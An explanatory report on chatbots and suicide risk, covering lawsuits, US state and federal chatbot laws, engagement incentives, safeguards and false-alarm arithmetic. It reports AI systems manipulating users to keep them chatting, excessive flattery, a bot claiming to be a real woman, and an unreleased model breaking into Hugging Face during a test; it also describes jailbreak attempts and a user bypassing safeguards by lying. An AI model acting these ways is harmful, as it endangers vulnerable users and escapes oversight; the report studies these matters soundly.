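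On the same day as the leak, Reuters also reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man who had cognitive difficulties after a stroke. He had a fatal fall on his way to meet a Meta chatbot character that had told him it was a real woman. Meta's new limits for teenagers would not have applied to him.

These dates suggest that pressure mattered, but they don't show how much. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it was already working on how its models respond to distress, and new safeguards take time to design. I suspect the lawsuits and press coverage led companies to give existing projects higher priority. Character.AI's ban is harder to explain that way, since it took an existing product away from some of its users.

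### The FTC inquiry and California's first law

On September 11, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law.

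The FTC asked how the companies test for harm, how much time people spend with companion chatbots, and how the companies make money from users' interactions, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Launches Inquiry Into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions*. The answers could show whether the features that endanger users also earn money.

A year later the FTC began a separate, wider investigation (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). By mid-October 2026, it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (Washenko, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*).

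California acted a month after the FTC's first orders. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations, with exceptions such as customer service bots. Its original duties were as follows:

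- A company may not offer a companion chatbot without a published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.
- It must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise.
- If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and it must take reasonable measures against sexual content.
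- From July 2027, it must report each year how many crisis referrals it made.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. This helps families because they don't have to show that a chatbot is a product, which is a central dispute in the suits against OpenAI. They still have to show that the violation caused an injury.

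The reporting duty will produce the same kind of number that OpenAI and Google have used in their defense, and such numbers don't show how the chatbot behaved after each referral.

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. According to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm. Newsom objected that it could amount to a ban on minors using these products. His concern was reasonable, because even the best product in MIRROR-Eval showed at least one harmful behavior in nearly half its conversations, so a court could find almost any current chatbot "capable" of harm.

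### Adam's Law

SB 243's extra protections for minors applied only when the company knew a user's age, so a company could avoid them by not finding out. Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, closes that gap by requiring companies either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Asking users their age will probably not be enough. Most of the new duties begin on July 1, 2027.

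The law is named after Adam Raine, and several provisions correspond to features that his parents blame in their complaint. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies to turn off push notifications and memory of past conversations by default for children. It also limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. According to the complaint, Adam's daily use was nearly twice the two-hour limit by March 2025.

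Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from flattering a child excessively, claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest or suggesting that the child needs to come back often. Unusually, these rules address harm that builds slowly as well as crises. But words such as "excessive" leave a lot for courts to decide.

If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must alert a parent whose account is linked, give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, or do both. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes alerts to parents as mandatory, but the law allows a company to choose the crisis line at that point. If the company later learns that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must tell a parent where practicable. It must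 also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, which should make it easier for a family to find out what happened.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue for actual damages, but the law sets no minimum award. Independent audits begin by 2029, but companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. This exemption probably covers Character.AI and Replika, which did far worse in MIRROR-Eval than the chatbots from OpenAI and Google.

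The legislature passed the bill by 39 votes to 0 and 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. The California Chamber of Commerce (2026) had opposed an earlier draft unless legislators amended it. OpenAI supported the final law. This makes commercial sense if OpenAI expected to adopt similar protections anyway, because the law also binds competitors that might otherwise offer teenagers warmer, less restricted chatbots.

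### Other states, Congress and other countries

Twelve US states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 1, 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Only the laws in California, New York and Hawaii were in force by then. New York has since passed a second, stricter law.

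| State | Distinctive rule | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| New York (second law) | Bans 12 categories of unsafe features for under-18s | January 1, 2027 |
| Oregon | Requires further intervention, based on clinical practice, if a user remains suicidal after a referral | January 1, 2027 |
| Washington | Restricts manipulative ways of keeping minors engaged | January 1, 2027 |
| Connecticut | Bars companion bots for minors if they are foreseeably capable of listed harms | 2027 |
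| Colorado | Requires companies to make reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages | 2027 |

Connecticut's rule resembles the one Newsom vetoed in California. Oregon's rule may matter most in a crisis, because a company can't satisfy it just by repeating a phone number. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* describes the Oregon and Washington laws as building on California's SB 243. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

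New York's second law, signed on October 28, 2026, prohibits chatbots from flattering children, encouraging them to keep secrets or claiming to have emotions. It also requires companies to offer more than one way of checking age, including one that doesn't use government identification, as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The state's attorney general can seek to have a chatbot shut down. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), the policy analyst Justine Gluck warns that several of the prohibited categories are vague or undefined. It could be hard to tell, for instance, whether a chatbot that praises a child's essay is flattering the child or teaching well.

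By mid-November 2026, Congress had considered several companion chatbot bills but enacted none. The most far-reaching is the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the bill, says that more than 400 parents wrote to the committee and that Maria Raine and Megan Garcia attended the vote.

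The main argument against the GUARD Act is that it would take useful chatbots away from children along with dangerous ones. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, says minors could lose tutors, coaches and sources of emotional support, and that the bill gives parents no say. This objection is stronger the more children chatbots help, but the trials so far have mostly enrolled adults.

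The House passed a milder bill, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 on June 29. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that it would require parental controls for chatbots, among other products, and let states keep stricter laws. Several senators called the House package "toothless", and a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own in early August, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In November, senators were trying to add child-safety measures to the annual defense bill, but the measure Mollenkamp (2026) describes in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* concerns suits over child sexual exploitation, not companion chatbots.

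Outside the United States, Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025, partly over inadequate age checks. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) covers the case. Since March 2026, industry codes in Australia have required companies to keep children out of sexual and self-harm conversations with companion chatbots. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would require a human to take over when a user expressed an intention to die.

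### The incentive to keep users coming back

Companies also have reasons to keep the features these laws restrict. People return to a chatbot that is warm and agrees with them. A chatbot's memory makes it harder for users to leave, because a rival's chatbot would have no information about them. A company that sells subscriptions or advertising earns more when people return, even if it never intended to make anyone dependent.

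The way companies test their products can favor flattery without anyone choosing it. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a chatbot to randomly chosen users and compares the results. Suppose that a million people use each version for two weeks. A change of one percentage point in how many people return would be unmistakable. But at the world suicide rate of 9 in 100,000 a year, the company should expect only

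$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{9}{100{,}000} \times \frac{2}{52} \approx 3.5$$

suicides in each group. If one version raised the risk by 20 percent, the expected number would be about 4.2, a difference that no test of this size could detect. The company would see the extra engagement and not the extra deaths.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, The New York Times, November 2025) reports that users given a new version of GPT-4o were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for the model's tone thought it was too flattering, but OpenAI released it anyway in April 2025 and withdrew it within days, after users complained. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't establish how often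 such crises happen or whether ChatGPT caused them.

In a post that May, OpenAI acknowledged much of this. It said some testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company's tests looked good and users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release. In August 2025, it said it did not measure success by time spent in ChatGPT, though it paid attention to whether people returned.

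The Times reports that this pressure had returned by October. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company was under intense competitive pressure. The company wanted to raise daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Within two months of the Raines' suit, executives were treating lost warmth as a business problem, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI weakened its safeguards.

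When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested publicly. The company restored the old model for paying subscribers within days and didn't retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. The eight states suing OpenAI allege that the company used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to build dependency, as Bernard and Hendrix describe. A company can profit from flattery without having planned it, so the states will need evidence of what OpenAI's executives intended or knew.

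Experimental evidence suggests that manipulation by companion apps keeps users in the conversation, at least briefly. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 conversations in which users of six apps said goodbye. In about two-fifths of them, the chatbot tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty. In experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Participants stayed mostly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment, and manipulative replies made them more inclined to quit the app. One of the six apps never used these tactics, so a companion app can operate without them.

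Kirk and colleagues found that users enjoyed friendlier chatbots more at first, but most of that advantage disappeared within a month, while users' attachment grew. A company that wants satisfied users for years might therefore choose a less friendly chatbot, but one that has to raise daily use by the end of the quarter probably won't.

### Lasting fixes and visible ones

If companies were responding only to bad press, we would expect them to do much more to add hotline messages than to make their chatbots less flattering. A hotline message is cheap to add and easy to show to a reporter or a judge, while making a chatbot less flattering reduces engagement and would be noticed by hardly anyone outside the company.

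OpenAI has done some of both. Its own tests show better replies about suicide, and GPT-5.5 did much better in MIRROR-Eval than Grok or the companion apps. GPT-5 was also less flattering than the model it replaced. Routing to reasoning models was a prominent part of the September 2025 plan, but by the next month OpenAI was sending distressed users of its faster models to GPT-5 Instant, a non-reasoning model, to get them help more quickly. That may be sensible, since someone in crisis shouldn't have to wait, but it shows how easily a company can revise a safeguard after announcing it.

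The alerts sent to parents may not be reliable either. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a blog post by the commentator Brinsa, describes a test in which two of four linked parents received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but a parent who has linked an account will probably take the lack of an alert as a sign that all is well.

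Character.AI is the clearest case of a visible change that left the underlying product unsafe. By mid-2026 it had been facing litigation for well over a year and had banned minors from open-ended chat, but its characters still scored badly in MIRROR-Eval, even with simulated adults, whom the ban doesn't cover. The test put each of three characters through 120 conversations, 80 with simulated adults and 40 with simulated minors. Best Friend, which did best of the three, showed five or more harmful behaviors in 102 of its 120 conversations, at least 62 of them with adults.

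The company had limited who could use its characters without making the characters safe. The limit protects a 14-year-old in crisis whom the age check catches, perhaps better than a somewhat safer character would, but it does nothing for an adult in the same crisis.

The threat of damages also weakens when a company has little money. According to Brinsa, Character.AI has filed for bankruptcy, and a bidder has offered $10 million for assets including the app and the records of users' conversations. If that is right, families who sue later may recover little from the company, and a new owner could keep the characters running. Grok is a different kind of failure. Its maker, xAI, received the same FTC order as OpenAI in September 2025, but Grok still did nearly as badly as the Character.AI characters the following summer.

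## Why protecting a vulnerable user differs from stopping a malicious one

When OpenAI concludes that someone is using ChatGPT to plan violence, it closes the account, bans any others the person holds and tells the police if an attack seems imminent, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The document also says that when a user may be suicidal, ChatGPT should avoid helping with the act, calm the situation and guide the person toward people who can help. Closing the account at least takes a tool away from a violent user, but it leaves a suicidal user in the same danger, and she may turn to a chatbot with weaker safeguards.

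### Adversaries and victims

A malicious user wants something the company means to withhold, so he rewords the request and tries again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes safety tests of a model released in September, scores some jailbreak tests with this in mind. An attacker gets *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt has an independent chance *q* of working, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is

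$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If a model fails on 1 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting harmful instructions at least once, and once is enough. Halving the failure rate only lowers that chance to 39 percent. For people in distress, a 1 percent failure rate means that one reply in a hundred is bad. That is a lot of bad replies at ChatGPT's scale, but they are spread over many people, and halving the rate would roughly halve the harm.

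Some vulnerable users do behave like adversaries. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, cites the writer Django Ellenhorn, who, while actively suicidal, got past a chatbot's safeguards by telling it that he wasn't suicidal and was a student doing research.

The two tasks also differ in what a company has to detect. Instructions for growing a deadly virus are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, so a company can filter the answer without knowing much about the user. Recognizing a crisis requires inferring a user's state of mind from what they write, sometimes over weeks, and people often hide it. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* cites a literature review that found about half of people who died by suicide had denied suicidal intent in the week or month before their death.

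Clinicians' best predictors of suicide are earlier attempts and self-harm, and most chatbots don't have access to that history. Even with it, prediction is poor. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide within the next couple of years. Risk can also rise and fall within a single conversation.

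A refusal is usually a complete answer to someone who wants a weapon, but only part of an answer to someone in distress. In one sample reply that OpenAI has published, ChatGPT responds to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. It acknowledges that he is frightened, tells him that no aircraft can do this, and takes him through a calming exercise. It suggests a doctor or a friend, then asks which part frightens him most. A good therapist similarly takes a patient's pain seriously while questioning the belief behind it, which a filter that can only block text cannot do.

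Mistakes also have different consequences in the two cases. Anthropic's broad block on biology questions inconvenienced legitimate researchers, but they could still get answers from a weaker model. Missing one capable attacker could lead to thousands of deaths, while missing a suicidal user could contribute to one. A false alarm about suicide might only produce an unnecessary hotline message, or it might lead to a police visit. People who expect the police may stop confiding in the chatbot, which makes the next crisis harder to detect.

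### How the safeguards work

In 2025, OpenAI retrained GPT-5 toward the behavior set out in detailed written guides, which described good and bad replies in conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating replies or advising on the approach.

Training shapes each reply, but a warning sign from last week may be missing from today's conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger. A separate model writes the notes, OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Some therefore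 probably contain mistakes, and one about someone's state of mind could affect ChatGPT's replies in several later conversations.

Once the system detects distress, it can route the conversation to a model that handles such conversations better. By contrast, Anthropic routes biology questions to a less capable model, because the stronger model's ability is the danger.

Crisis referral is the most common safeguard. ChatGPT gives the number of the 988 crisis line in the United States and a local service or an international directory elsewhere, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*. In Claude, a classifier triggers a banner with links to crisis services. Anthropic also shows the banner to people engaging with fiction that centers on suicide. A novelist can ignore it, so showing it too often does little harm.

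Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* explains that Claude also offers a safety plan. Clinicians use this term for a written list of a person's warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact, and steps to make their surroundings safer. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that a hotline number alone is not a safety plan.

Age prediction determines which rules apply. If OpenAI's system classifies a user as probably under 18, ChatGPT should refuse romantic role-play and apply stricter limits on topics such as eating disorders and self-harm. Adults misclassified as teenagers get this more restricted version, and teenagers the system misses get the adult one. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor in all six categories of OpenAI's tests for teenagers. But OpenAI ran those tests with the teen protections switched on, so they measure how the model responds when those protections apply,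 not how often teenagers are correctly identified.

Parental alerts and trusted contacts bring in another person. Trained reviewers help decide when OpenAI alerts a parent, who cannot read the conversations. For adults, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a voluntary version:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to reach out first.
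3. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation.
4. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message that self-harm came up and that it would be good to check in. The message contains no details from the conversation.

OpenAI aims to finish each review within an hour, which is quick for human review but may be too slow for someone in immediate danger. Isolated people may need this safeguard most, but they are also the least likely to have anyone to name.

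### How well they perform

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that retraining had cut replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65 to 80 percent, though the size of the improvement depended on who judged the replies.

| Subject of conversation | Fall in substandard replies in real use | Fall compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Replies meeting the guides in automated tests, before and after |
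|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

In the automated tests, failures on emotional reliance fell from 50 to 3 percent, a 94 percent drop, whereas clinicians found a 42 percent drop. The baselines differ, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and the automated tests used an earlier GPT-5. But the automated tests also measure how closely replies follow the guides OpenAI used in training, and a model could learn to follow those guides very well while becoming only somewhat more helpful to people in trouble.

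In May 2026 OpenAI reported further gains, saying its updates had improved safe replies about suicide and self-harm by 50 percent in long conversations and by 39 percent when the signs were spread over several conversations. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so the 50 percent improvement could be from 60 to 90 percent or from 20 to 30. It later reported that GPT-6 Astra made significant gains on conversations where no single message reveals the danger. These tests, too, used deliberately difficult cases.

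In Anthropic's single-message tests from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 percent of requests that involved clear risk. But Anthropic acknowledges that users' intentions are often ambiguous and that the right response isn't always obvious. In June 2026, it reported that some of Mythos 5 and Fable 5's replies about suicide and self-harm were worse than those of earlier models. It largely fixed this by changing claude.ai's system prompt, the standing instructions the app gives the model. Other companies that build products on the same model write their own instructions, so they may not benefit from the fix.

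Anthropic reports that the later Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as its predecessor on tests that included user wellbeing, though some replies were longer and more detailed than they should have been. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude using accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds. It found that Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject.

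Google's approach is stricter. Saltz and Leibowicz report that when Gemini's filter finds a high probability of suicide or self-harm, it redirects the user to crisis resources and does not continue the conversation. The available performance figure comes from MIRROR-Eval, a test from outside Google, in which Gemini's share of conversations with five or more harmful behaviors was about twice GPT-5.5's. Either the filter missed many of those crises or it was not active in the test.

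### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that a detector checks ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, and that 0.15 percent of them, or 1.2 million, are in crisis. The detector catches 90 percent of these people and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. These two rates are made up for illustration, but they would be respectable for such a difficult task. Each week the detector produces

$$1{,}200{,}000 \times 0.90 = 1{,}080{,}000 \text{ true alarms}$$

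$$798{,}800{,}000 \times 0.01 = 7{,}988{,}000 \text{ false alarms}$$

Only 12 percent of the alarms are correct. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million, which would raise both totals without changing the proportion.

The false alarms also accumulate. If they occurred at random, a user who was never in crisis would have a 41 percent chance of at least one in a year. In practice, they would probably affect the same people repeatedly, such as nurses, crime novelists and teenagers with a dark sense of humor.

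If a detector wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of the other users, 57 percent of its flags would be correct. But a stricter detector usually misses more real cases. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of dangerous conversations.

Human reviewers can remove many false alarms, but reviewing nine million alarms a week, at five minutes each, would take almost 19,000 people working full-time. Trusted Contact is manageable partly because it covers only people who have signed up, and presumably also because OpenAI sends its reviewers only the most serious alarms.

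With 7.4 false alarms for every true one, a response does more good than harm only if it helps each person in crisis more than 7.4 times as much as it hurts each person flagged by mistake. A hotline message easily meets this standard, since most people can ignore one they don't need.

Whether to alert a parent is harder to judge. In many families, a false alarm would lead to nothing worse than an awkward conversation. But a teenager's distress may come from home, or the alert may reveal something the teenager has good reason to hide. The Jed Foundation, a charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, asks companies in its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* to help teenagers confide in another adult when home is unsafe. An automatic alert to the linked parent doesn't do that.

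Calling the police after every alarm would be indefensible because it would produce nearly eight million mistaken reports a week, and most of the correct alarms would concern people who were not about to act. Roughly 28,000 suicide attempts are expected each week among ChatGPT's users. Even if all of them came from the 1.2 million users in crisis, only about one alarm in 360 would involve someone who attempted suicide that week.

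A police visit can also do harm. People who have been through suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that forced rescue can be dangerous, especially for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence. Some people avoid hotlines because they fear being held in a psychiatric hospital against their will.

Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that reports users to the police over self-harm. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not do so, out of respect for users' privacy. According to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since suggested that alerting the authorities could be "reasonable" when minors express suicidal intent. The arithmetic doesn't rule out such alerts in a few cases where trained reviewers have judged the danger to be imminent. OpenAI already refers threats against others to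 the police after this kind of review.

### Whether a chatbot should end the conversation

The essay *The Other Half of AI Safety* (May 2026) asks why chatbots stop a request for help with a weapon outright but give a user who talks about suicide a link to a hotline. The first response is an example of gating, in which a system ends the conversation or withholds an answer outright when it detects a topic. The question suggests that companies take the deaths of their own users less seriously than attacks on strangers.

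A company can restrict the information, the conversation or both. The case for restricting information about suicide methods is strong, and OpenAI says it already trains ChatGPT to refuse such instructions. The Raines allege that ChatGPT gave their son both crisis resources and information about methods. If so, a hard stop on the information would have addressed that failure while still letting ChatGPT talk to him. In an interview with Psychiatric Times (2025), the clinician Whiteside calls for hard stops on encouraging harm and on language that romanticizes suicide. Whiteside also wants chatbots to guide people through simple steps, such as paced breathing, to help them wait until the worst has passed.

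Ending the conversation is harder to justify with a vulnerable user than with a malicious one. Tech Policy Press' *How Collaboration Can Enable Action on AI and Mental Health* warns that refusing to discuss mental health could amount to "abandoning users in a time of crisis". Some of those users have no one else they are willing to talk to. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) quotes a woman who worried about sharing traumatic memories with AI but believed it had saved her life. Before cutting people off, a company should weigh the possible loss of such help.

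Clinicians generally favor staying with the person. Therapists regard a trusting relationship as the basis for everything else, and they help a patient write a safety plan instead of just handing over a phone number. Saltz and Leibowicz also cite research on the "warm handoff", in which one provider puts the patient directly in touch with the next. Warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. A chatbot's hotline link is much more like an electronic referral than a warm handoff.

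This evidence comes from human professionals, and none of it compares a chatbot that stops with one that continues. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists applying such guidance to AI among the field's unsolved problems. A therapist who stays with a patient has training, colleagues and a legal duty of care, whereas a chatbot may become less safe as the conversation goes on.

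Whether to stop a chatbot or let it continue therefore depends on how well it replies. Character.AI's Therapist did so badly in MIRROR-Eval that stopping it and connecting the user to a person would very likely be safer. The case for continuing is much stronger for Claude Sonnet 5, which did best in that test, as long as it withholds dangerous information throughout.

Crisis organizations train members of the public as "gatekeepers", who ask someone directly about suicide, persuade them to accept help and refer them to it. A person Saltz and Leibowicz consulted suggested that chatbots could do the same, continuing to talk to the user long enough to get them to someone qualified, without trying to be their therapist. But some users prefer talking to AI and don't want to be passed to a human, so persuading them may be the hardest part.

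### Privacy and the choices of adults

To detect a crisis, a company has to examine conversations that people regard as private. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82 percent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, more so than email or social media posts. Nearly half had discussed health with a chatbot anyway. These users lack the legal protections that cover what American patients tell their doctors.

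Companies also read conversations for reasons unrelated to crises. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a report by the news site 404 Media on Project Lily, in which contractors rate the quality of ChatGPT's replies. The contractors don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates where the person may live. OpenAI first uses a filter to remove personal information, but acknowledges that the filter can miss some.

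In September 2026, two users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that the company misled them about privacy and let outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. No court has tested these claims yet. Reviewing replies for quality is different from checking whether someone is in danger, but a frightened user may not know or care which is happening. If fear that strangers will read their chats keeps people from mentioning suicide, crisis detection will miss them.

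Being open about human review is the right policy, and in Europe the law requires it. The EU's highest court ruled in September 2025 that a company must tell people, when it collects their data, who will receive it, even if the recipient could not identify anyone. But a clear warning that a person may read the conversation could discourage the disclosures that reviewers need to see. Companies can reduce that risk by keeping crisis review separate from quality rating, limiting who can see the conversations and telling users exactly what an alert would contain.

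An adult's wishes also matter more when a company is trying to protect them than when it is trying to stop them from harming others. Nobody has a right to get help with a biological weapon, so a company can refuse that request without weighing the user's wishes. An adult who talks about despair has a much stronger claim to decide who hears about it. Clinicians sometimes override a patient's wishes in an emergency, but only under legal rules and after a structured assessment. A chatbot company doesn't have a clinician's legal duty and usually doesn't know the user's history.

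Trusted Contact handles this conflict better than a call to the police would, because people can decide while they are well whom they would want to hear from in a crisis. But it only helps those who find the option in their settings and choose to use it. OpenAI could reach more people by asking every adult once whether they would like to name someone.

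## Which harms receive the most safeguard effort

AI companies don't publish what they spend on preventing each kind of harm. One of the few public figures comes from OpenAI, which said in August 2026 that a new monitoring system adds roughly 20 percent to the computing its most capable models need. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes classifiers that check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI introduced the system after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The 20 percent figure covers monitoring what the model does, and there is no comparable public figure for detecting users in crisis.

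Staff numbers are also hard to use as a measure of effort. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Even an accurate headcount could mislead, because an engineer who improves classifiers may be working on safeguards against both suicide and weapons-related harm.

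### How hard the safeguards are to break

The UK AI Security Institute judges safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares biological misuse tests on two models released six months apart. The earlier model took 10 minutes, because a publicly known weakness still worked. The later one took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as much effort, and the testers had to develop a new attack. The Institute calls biological misuse "one of the most heavily defended domains".

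The gap between different harms within a single model can be nearly as large. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the difference to companies' "dedicated investment" in a small set of dangers. As a result, a model can look very robust in its developer's report even though people are posting toxic text from it within days. If companies mainly guarded against bad publicity, we would expect toxic text to be harder to extract than help with biological misuse.

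The Institute also thinks differences between systems usually depend mainly on how much effort a company has put into building and testing its defenses, and on which systems it chooses to protect most heavily. More capable models are not automatically safer. In one public competition, capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

A model that takes 30 times as long to break didn't necessarily take 30 times as much effort to protect. The Institute says some kinds of misuse are easier to defend against because they have few harmless uses. A company can refuse a narrow set of questions about viruses without most customers noticing, whereas a filter that caught every hateful sentence would also block historians and novelists. The Institute also reports the weaknesses it finds so that companies can fix them, and its choice of what to test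 therefore partly determines which defenses improve.

Protecting a company's reputation may also take less effort than stopping an attacker. Most of the embarrassment comes from what a chatbot writes to ordinary users, and basic training prevents most of that. A screenshot of an insult does less damage if someone spent ten minutes extracting it. So although the jailbreak times show that companies work hard on biology safeguards, they don't show that companies neglect their image.

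The measure hardly applies to vulnerable users, because most people in crisis are not trying to defeat safeguards. In a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, the AI Security Institute found that 33 percent had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year and 4 percent did so daily. The survey shows how many people could be exposed to a bad reply, but it doesn't measure how well companies protect them.

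In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI tested four models' safeguards against chemical, biological and cyber misuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those on Google's and xAI's did not. Anthropic and OpenAI also did better than Google and xAI in MIRROR-Eval, the test with simulated suicidal users. This is weak evidence of a link, because the same two companies would rank in the top two on both tests about one time in six even if the rankings were unrelated. The tests also mostly used different models, and one of the MIRROR-Eval researchers works at FAR.AI. Still, the results suggest that some companies put more into safeguards of every kind, and that protecting against weapons need not mean protecting people in distress less.

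### What researchers study

The leading AI conferences published about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 of them on safety. Chalkidis and Søgaard found only 10 about threats to people's thinking or mental health, and none on deskilling, the gradual loss of abilities that people hand over to AI.

The two most popular safety topics in academic research were false information, and discrimination and hate speech. Malicious use came third, well behind. The idea that effort goes to embarrassing outputs therefore fits academic research much better than it fits the jailbreak tests.

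Chalkidis and Søgaard counted papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. Their published keywords for mental health are "mental", "psychological", "emotional" and "well-being", and those for addiction include "dopamine" and "dependence". They couldn't check thousands of papers by hand, so they searched for more specific phrases to avoid false matches. They say they care more about the general trend than the exact numbers.

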